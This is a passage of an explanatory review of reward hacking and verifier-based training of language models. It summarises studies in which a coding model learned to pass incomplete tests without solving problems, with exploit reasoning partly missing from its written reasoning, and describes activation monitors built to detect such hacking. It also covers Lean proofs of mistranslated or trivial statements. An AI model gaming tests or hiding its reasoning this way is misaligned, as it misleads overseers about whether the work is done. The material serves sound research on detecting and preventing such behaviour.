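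The same models rarely planned far ahead when they wrote rhyming couplets. Hanna and Ameisen contrast this with a 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which a feature for "rabbit" controlled both the rhyme and the words before it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) notes that earlier work left open where information about planned words is stored in a model and whether it moves as the model writes. Choosing a word in advance is very different from pursuing the same goal across many situations.

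### Coding models that learned about their tests

A model can exploit an evaluator without a stable goal, as long as it has learned what the evaluator accepts. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, tracked how this knowledge developed. They looked for warning signs in the policy's activations, whereas Adversarial Reward Auditing, which all three also worked on, looks for them in the reward model's activations.

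The main experiment trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on 3,200 programming problems. The reward was the share of tests a program passed, but the set of tests was incomplete, so a program could pass them all without solving the problem. A complete set of tests, never used in training, served as the outside check.

The pass rate on the incomplete tests rose to 0.86. On the complete tests it peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12, leaving a proxy gap of 0.74. By the end, about 65% of programs counted as hacks, meaning they scored at least 0.8 on the incomplete tests and below 0.1 on the complete ones.

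Beigi and colleagues divide the model's knowledge of its evaluator into three components. They measured each in the model's written reasoning, its answers to direct questions about fixed programs, and its activations. Two other language models scored the reasoning and the answers from 0 to 5. The table shows the approximate training step at which each component emerged.

| Component | What the model does | Step, from activations | Step, from answers |
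|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness self-assessment | Judges whether a program solves the problem | 22 | 27 |
| Proxy recognition | Predicts whether limited tests would accept it | 43 | 47 |
| Exploit reasoning | Explains how it could pass without solving the problem | 96 | 103 |

Sustained hacking, meaning a hack rate of at least 25% at two consecutive checkpoints, began at about step 164. At step 40, the model treated hacks as correct solutions in 82% of its reasoning about them. By step 200 it did so in only 14%, and in 74% it acknowledged that they were wrong. About a third of the exploit reasoning that direct questions revealed was missing from the model's written reasoning.

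### Finding and removing the directions

To read a component from activations, the researchers compared the model's internal state on programs that had led to high-scoring and low-scoring answers:

v = average activation for scores of 4 or 5 − average activation for scores of 0 or 1

They recorded the activations after the model had read a question but before it began to answer. How far an activation h points along v indicates whether the component is present. Given one high-scoring and one low-scoring example, this measure ranked them correctly 85% to 90% of the time, depending on the component, compared with 50% for guessing.

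The researchers built these vectors at step 200, when hacking was already common, and then applied them to earlier checkpoints. The early dates in the activation column therefore depend on hindsight. A developer watching a first training run would not have the vectors in time unless vectors from a previous run also worked on the new one.

To test whether the model uses these directions, Beigi and colleagues removed them from its activations as it wrote programs:

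h′ = h − α · [(v · h) / ‖v‖²] · v

If h = (3, 4), v = (1, 0) and α = 1, the result is (0, 4), which has no component along v. Removing all three directions lowered the hack rate by 26 percentage points, more than removing random directions did. Accuracy on coding problems without an evaluator fell only from 0.61 to 0.59.

This is good evidence that the directions contribute to hacking, but removing them didn't turn hacks into solutions. The model had more ordinary failures and wrote fewer honest partial solutions that passed the incomplete tests. The researchers don't consider removal a clean remedy.

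### Testing the forecasts

Beigi and colleagues combined the three components into one score, the share of a fixed set of hacks for which the model's answers earned at least 4 on every component. They then tested whether this score predicted the hack rate 20 steps later, using 200 checkpoints from before sustained hacking began.

| Current hack rate | Later rate, low score | Later rate, medium score | Later rate, high score |
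|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 5% | 18% | 37% |
| Intermediate | 12% | 31% | 56% |
| 15–30% | 25% | 48% | 63% |

A model with a high score that hardly hacked soon hacked more than a model with a low score that already hacked at a moderate rate. On average, the score passed 0.35 about 40 steps before sustained hacking began, although the researchers call that threshold descriptive.

Model judges assigned the labels, and people who checked 600 of them agreed with 92%. A more serious problem is that the scoring guide gives high marks for a clear and specific verdict on a program, even if the verdict is wrong. By this measure, the model had begun to assess its own correctness by step 27, yet at step 40 most of its reasoning still described hacks as correct.

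The questions also hint that the evaluator may have a weakness. One is whether a "limited proxy evaluator" would accept the program, and another is how the program could pass despite failing the task. A high score therefore shows that the model can analyse a weakness when prompted to look for one, but not that it was considering the weakness unprompted.

Training time is another possible explanation. Both the score and the hack rate rise during training, so checkpoints with high scores may simply be later ones. The table controls for the current hack rate but not for the training step.

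Experiments that changed the reward at about step 180 partly answer this objection. With random rewards, the score fell from 0.74 towards its original level of about 0.15, so it doesn't simply rise as training continues, though random rewards might also have made the model worse at answering questions in general. When the researchers fixed two of the tests' three known weaknesses, hacking shifted to the third, and exploit reasoning about that weakness rose 12 to 17 steps before the hacking did.

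When the complete tests became the reward, the hack rate fell from 40% to 3%, but the score stayed above 0.7. After the incomplete tests returned, sustained hacking resumed within 22 steps. The score is therefore better understood as a measure of ability than of intent, and it predicts hacking only while the reward can be exploited. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a higher score than the main model (0.82 vs. 0.78) but a lower hack rate (48% vs. 65%). These experiments don't show whether such a model wants reward, a question also raised in the debate over Turner's argument.

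The score also correlated with harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, accounting for 77% of the variation between checkpoints. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that a shared trend over time could produce this correlation, but they point out that the score rose first, about 45 steps before the bad answers did. An early warning would produce that order, but so would two unrelated trends that started at different times.

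### Detecting reward hacking from activations

In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) built a monitor that works without asking the model questions. For each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, they fine-tuned one version on ordinary instructions and another on examples of reward hacking. They passed the activations for each token through a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a list of features that are mostly zero, and trained a simple classifier on the results to tell which version had produced them.

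The researchers tested the monitor on models that were fine-tuned on mixtures of the two datasets and not used to train it. GPT-4o labelled each answer as a hack or not. The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged answers that were hacks with the share of hacks that the monitor flagged. A perfect score is 1.

| Reward-hacking examples in the mixture | Falcon3-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
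|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |

These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how common hacks were. A monitor that flags every answer is useless, but its F1 score is 2q/(1 + q), where q is the share of answers that are hacks. If q is 80%, it scores 0.89.

The classifier also learned to recognise the version of the model, not individual hacks, so it may have picked up other differences between the two datasets, such as style or subject matter. Its agreement with GPT-4o suggests that it learned something relevant, but GPT-4o can make mistakes, and Wilhelm and colleagues list their use of a language model as a judge among the study's limitations.

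Wilhelm and colleagues present the monitor as a way to catch reward hacking before the model finishes writing. The scores in the table are based on the monitor's average output over complete answers, so they don't show whether it can do this. When the models reasoned before answering, the signal in Llama was strongest near the start of the reasoning and then faded, so an early alarm might work for that model. In Qwen, the signal rose towards the end.

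## Training against a proof checker or a running program

A system can write its own problems and answers while a program interpreter or proof checker determines which answers are right. If the check is sound, wrong answers can't keep raising the reward the way they can when training rewards confidence or agreement.

### Why checking can be easier than solving

Suppose a model has to find a function whose derivative is x cos x. Finding one takes a technique such as integration by parts, which is easy to get wrong. To check an attempt F, a program only has to estimate its slope at a few points,

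[F(x + 0.001) − F(x − 0.001)] / 0.002

and compare the result with x cos x. The table tests two attempts.

| x | x cos x | Slope of x sin x + cos x | Slope of x sin x − cos x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.540 | 0.540 | 2.223 |
| 2 | −0.832 | −0.832 | 0.986 |

The check catches the wrong sign in the second attempt without being given the right answer. But that attempt passes at x = 0, so a checker that tested only that point would reward it. Choosing the points at random after the model has answered makes it unlikely that a wrong answer will pass by chance. LADDER, a 2025 method, uses numerical checks like this one on integrals.

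Some problems lack this asymmetry. Adding up the length of a delivery route is easy, but confirming that no shorter route exists can be as hard as finding the shortest one.

### Puzzles that Python checks

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained language models on programming puzzles that the models made up themselves. Each round has four steps:

1. The model sees a few of its earlier puzzles and writes a different one, usually a short program and an input.
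2. Python runs the program twice. The system discards the puzzle if the program fails, returns nothing, uses a banned package or gives two different outputs. Otherwise, it records the output.
3. The same model tries to work out a missing part of the puzzle, and Python checks its answer.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the model on both jobs, writing puzzles and solving them.

| Task | What the model sees | What it must produce | What Python checks |
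|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Program and input | The output | The output matches the recorded one |
| Abduction | Program and output | An input | The program turns this input into that output |
| Induction | Half of a set of inputs and outputs, with a description | A program | The program gives the right output for the whole set |

In abduction, any input that produces the given output is correct. If a program returns the second-smallest number in a list and the output is 5, the lists [2, 5] and [5, 1, 9] both earn the reward.

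The solver's reward depends only on whether its answer is right and in the required format. For writing a puzzle, the reward is 1 − s, where s is the share of the model's own attempts that solve it, or 0 if all or none of them do. A puzzle the model solves on two of eight attempts gives a reward of 0.75, while one it solves on seven gives 0.125.

Rewarding a model for puzzles it finds hard could recreate the noisy-television problem. A guess at a random digit is right one time in ten, so over many attempts the model would receive a reward of about 0.9 for a program that prints a random digit, however long training went on. Running each program twice and rejecting it if the outputs differ removes nine in ten of these programs. Zhao and colleagues justify this rule more simply, on the grounds that random programs are harder to check.

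The table shows each model's average score on standard coding and maths problems, which were not part of the training.

| Starting model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion parameters | 35.0 | 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 40.2 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 40.1 | 53.3 |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 16.0 | 19.2 |

The 7-billion-parameter model beat the best comparable model trained on human-written problems by 1.8 points. Most of its gain was in maths, where its average rose from 23.9 to 39.1 although it had trained only on code. Some of this gain may come from ability the model already had, since Qwen's own instruction-tuned model of the same size scored 37.0 in maths without this training.

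The Python check also covers only the answer. Zhao and colleagues report that the Llama model occasionally wrote worrying things in its reasoning, which the reward did not discourage.

### Proofs that Lean checks

A proof has no output to compare with a recorded one, but a proof assistant can check it. In Lean, a widely used proof assistant, a statement and its proof are both computer code, and a core program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step is valid. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, learned to write such proofs. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe its main training loop:

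1. A language model translated about 1 million maths problems from ordinary language into Lean. It wrote many versions of each, for a total of about 80 million statements.
2. The system picked a statement and decided at random whether to try to prove it or disprove it. It favoured statements that were new or that it could solve only some of the time.
3. A network with 3 billion parameters suggested next steps and estimated how many more the proof would need. A search tried the suggestions in Lean, which rejected invalid steps and showed what was left to prove.
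4. If the search found a complete proof or disproof, its steps joined the training data. Failed attempts did not.

Each step subtracts 1 point, so shorter proofs score higher. The network's estimate of the remaining steps is an internal score that can send the search in the wrong direction, but it can't put a false proof into the training data because Lean checks every finished proof. A final check also confirms that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, which prevents the prover from assuming whatever it needs.

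The table shows the share of hand-translated competition problems that AlphaProof solved, by computing time per problem on one of Google's AI chips.

| Computing time | Olympiad problems | Putnam problems |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

In the last two rows, AlphaProof also trained on variants of each problem before trying to solve it. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the five problems outside geometry, taking two to three days on each. Another system solved the geometry problem, and together they scored 28 out of 42 points, equivalent to a silver medal.

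Many of the translations used in training were wrong. In tests, the translator correctly translated 60% of 50 olympiad problems and 64% of 50 Putnam problems. Hubert and colleagues argue that wrong translations are still useful for training, because a mistranslated problem is a definite mathematical statement that the system can try to prove or disprove. In a competition, a proof of the wrong statement would score no points, so experts translated the 2024 problems themselves.

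### A learned verifier

Mathematicians mostly write proofs in ordinary language, which Lean can't read. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo et al., 2025) trained a language model to check such proofs, then used its scores to train a model that writes proofs. A learned verifier can have the same weaknesses as any other reward model, and much of the method is designed to limit them.

Mathematicians first scored a sample of proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1. The verifier learned to list a proof's faults and give a score s′. It earned a reward of 1 − |s′ − s|, where s was the expert's score. The verifier could still earn full reward on a bad proof by giving the right score and inventing the faults. Experts therefore graded the verifier's criticisms too, and a second model, the meta-verifier, learned to predict those grades.

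With the meta-verifier's score as part of the verifier's reward, the average quality of the criticisms, as measured by the meta-verifier itself, rose from 0.85 to 0.96. This is an internal score and needs outside confirmation. The verifier's accuracy at predicting the experts' scores stayed the same.

The proof writer has to assess its own work, and its reward is

0.76 · (proof score) + 0.24 · (quality of the self-assessment)

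The model gets no reward if it writes a worthless proof and calls it perfect. It gets up to 0.24 if it describes the faults accurately, and 1 for a perfect proof with an accurate assessment. Inflating its grade therefore lowers its reward, whereas it raised the reward of the models that Africa and Ting rewarded with their own grades.

As the proofs improved, their faults became harder to find. Shao and colleagues had the verifier review each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked any faults it reported. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the reviews that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If no review found a genuine fault, the proof received 1. This procedure replaced expert labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training, and Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgements.

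Repeated reviews work well against faults that the verifier sometimes detects. If each review has a 20% chance of finding a fault, the chance that 64 independent reviews all miss it is less than one in a million. But if the verifier never detects a certain kind of fault, extra reviews don't help, just as a larger ensemble can't correct an error that all its members share.

The best evidence that the scores still reflected the quality of the proofs comes from experts who graded the final model's contest proofs. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. The proofs that fully solved a problem had also passed all 64 of the model's own reviews. Some of the paper's comparisons with other models are less convincing because they rely on the paper's own verifier.

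### The Countdown experiment

He et al. tested whether a model could check its own answers without first learning from expert scores. They used Countdown puzzles, in which the player combines given numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. For example, 25, 7, 6 and 3 can make 36 as (25 − 7) × 6 ÷ 3. There are 7,680 ways to order four numbers, bracket them and choose the operations, but checking one takes only three calculations.

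They trained two Qwen3 base models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on 4,000 puzzles. After writing an expression, the model received a checklist asking whether the expression used the right numbers and equalled the target. Its verdict was the reward. (One sentence in the paper could mean that a scoring program set the reward, but elsewhere the paper calls the model's verdict the proxy used in training.)

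Around step 200, reward accuracy (here, the share of correct verdicts) fell. He et al. think the policy was trying to exploit the verifier. Reward accuracy then recovered and settled above 50%, while the true reward kept rising. Both models also did better on separate puzzles than models trained with trajectory-level entropy.

The recovery in reward accuracy is weaker evidence than it seems. A verifier that accepted everything would be right exactly as often as the policy was, so its reward accuracy would rise as the policy improved. The rise in true reward is stronger evidence, because a policy can't learn from such a verifier.

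He et al. class this reward as external because it relies on checking being easier than solving. But a model's verdicts on its own answers also fit their definition of intrinsic rewards as "generated solely by the model itself". The effect of the prompt is another reason to call the reward internal, since a calculator's answer doesn't depend on how someone words the question. The smaller base model learned with only one of two checklists, while an instruction-tuned version learned with both, improving from above 60% accuracy to above 80%.

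This seems better described as an internal reward that can work because the check is easy. Arithmetic determines the right verdict, but the model still has to reach it. A short program could check these puzzles perfectly, so the experiment is mainly useful as a guide to tasks where no such program exists.

### The proofs of autumn 2026

Lean can also check proofs that people have not yet understood. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on a standard method of approximation is NP-hard, so probably no fast method can do it. Lean has checked a version of the proof.

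Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that hardly anyone had understood any of the proofs a day after their release. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help. Other results in the release include a proof that randomness adds no power to computation with very little memory, and a faster method of multiplying matrices.

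An unreleased OpenAI model produced the results, and only some of them have Lean versions. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) repeats OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". These proofs show how much a checker can certify, but they are not evidence that training against a checker produced the model's ability, since its training may have included many other rewards.

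### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement matches what its author meant. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with three versions of the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set, such as an interval that includes its endpoints, reaches a maximum. Lean accepts all three as well-formed statements.

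| Version | What it says | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | If the set isn't empty, some x in it has f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in it | The intended theorem |
| Missing condition | The same, but for any compact set | False, because an empty set has no x |
| Reversed order | For every y in the set, some x in it has f(y) ≤ f(x) | Trivially true, because x can equal y |

A prover could prove the last version in a line or two without showing anything about maximums. In the paper's pilot study, 19% of machine translations of graduate-level statements changed the meaning.

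*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela et al., 2026) found a higher error rate with an agent based on GPT-5.2. The agent translated 227 statements from university textbooks, and 198 of the translations compiled, which means Lean accepted them as well-formed. Human reviewers confirmed that at least 54 of these (27%) were wrong. Most of the agent's improvement in compiling came from seeing Lean's error messages, but nearly half of the extra statements that compiled failed a test of meaning. The compilation rate is therefore another proxy, which the agent could raise without translating more accurately.

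Newer models make far fewer of these mistakes. Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. A GPT-5.2 judge rejected 54 translations that compiled, but a further review found that only four of them were wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the reviewers, so the review wasn't fully independent.

A check can also pass when there is almost nothing to check. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes a system that counted a translation as successful if the Lean file compiled. In its first run, all five files were empty. The developers then required each file to contain a substantive declaration, and the next failure was a definition that replaced a mathematical property with "True".

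Other errors are easier to overlook. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 3 − 5 equals 0. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) found benchmark problems whose meaning had changed for this reason. It also found translations with contradictory assumptions, from which a prover can prove any statement. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found formal problems that included the answer when the original wording did not.

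Even a low rate of errors in formal statements can matter when a prover searches for open problems it can solve. Suppose 40 of 1,000 formal statements misstate the original problem and half of those are easy to prove, while the prover can solve 1% of the correctly stated problems. It will prove about 20 misstated problems and 10 correctly stated ones, so about two thirds of its apparent discoveries will be mistakes. Selection favours errors here, as it does in the best-of-100 example.

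*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection of 7,559 Lean statements, many of them open problems. Experts review every addition, but contributors have still had to fix 291 mistranslations. AlphaProof regularly tries to prove or disprove the statements. When people inspect its results, they mostly find errors in the statements, which the maintainers then correct.

The collection also partly solves this problem, because people wrote and reviewed its statements before anyone had the proofs, so a prover can't choose a statement to suit its proof. In 2026, proofs of statements already in the collection confirmed a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and a solution to the Hopf problem, two famous questions in algebra and geometry. OpenAI also used one of the collection's statements, with only technical changes, when it proved that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations,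 which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time.

### Where checking is expensive

He et al. argue that external rewards remain reliable as models improve, because a compiler doesn't become a weaker verifier when programs get more sophisticated. This is reasonable for Lean's kernel, but not for an incomplete set of tests. The tests stay the same while the model gets better at finding what they miss, as happened with coding models that learned to pass tests without solving the problems.

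They also suggest getting external rewards from ordinary text. A model can reason about a passage, predict what comes next and earn a reward if the prediction is right. The model can't change the answer because the text is already written. The method also works on subjects that have no proof checker. But the reward measures whether the model predicted what someone wrote, and what they wrote may be false.

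Even in mathematics, a proof checker measures only part of what people value. OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture passed Lean's check, but Moshkovitz complained of unclear arguments and irrelevant citations. Training a model only to produce valid proofs does not reward readability. Hubert and colleagues note that research also involves inventing new concepts and judging which questions are interesting, and they have no reward for either.

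For essays, advice or plans, the nearest equivalent to a proof checker may be a learned verifier like DeepSeekMath-V2's. Training that verifier depended on experts who could recognise a flawed proof, and on faults that another model could confirm once they were pointed out. A flaw in an economic policy may not show for years, and experts may still disagree about it then.
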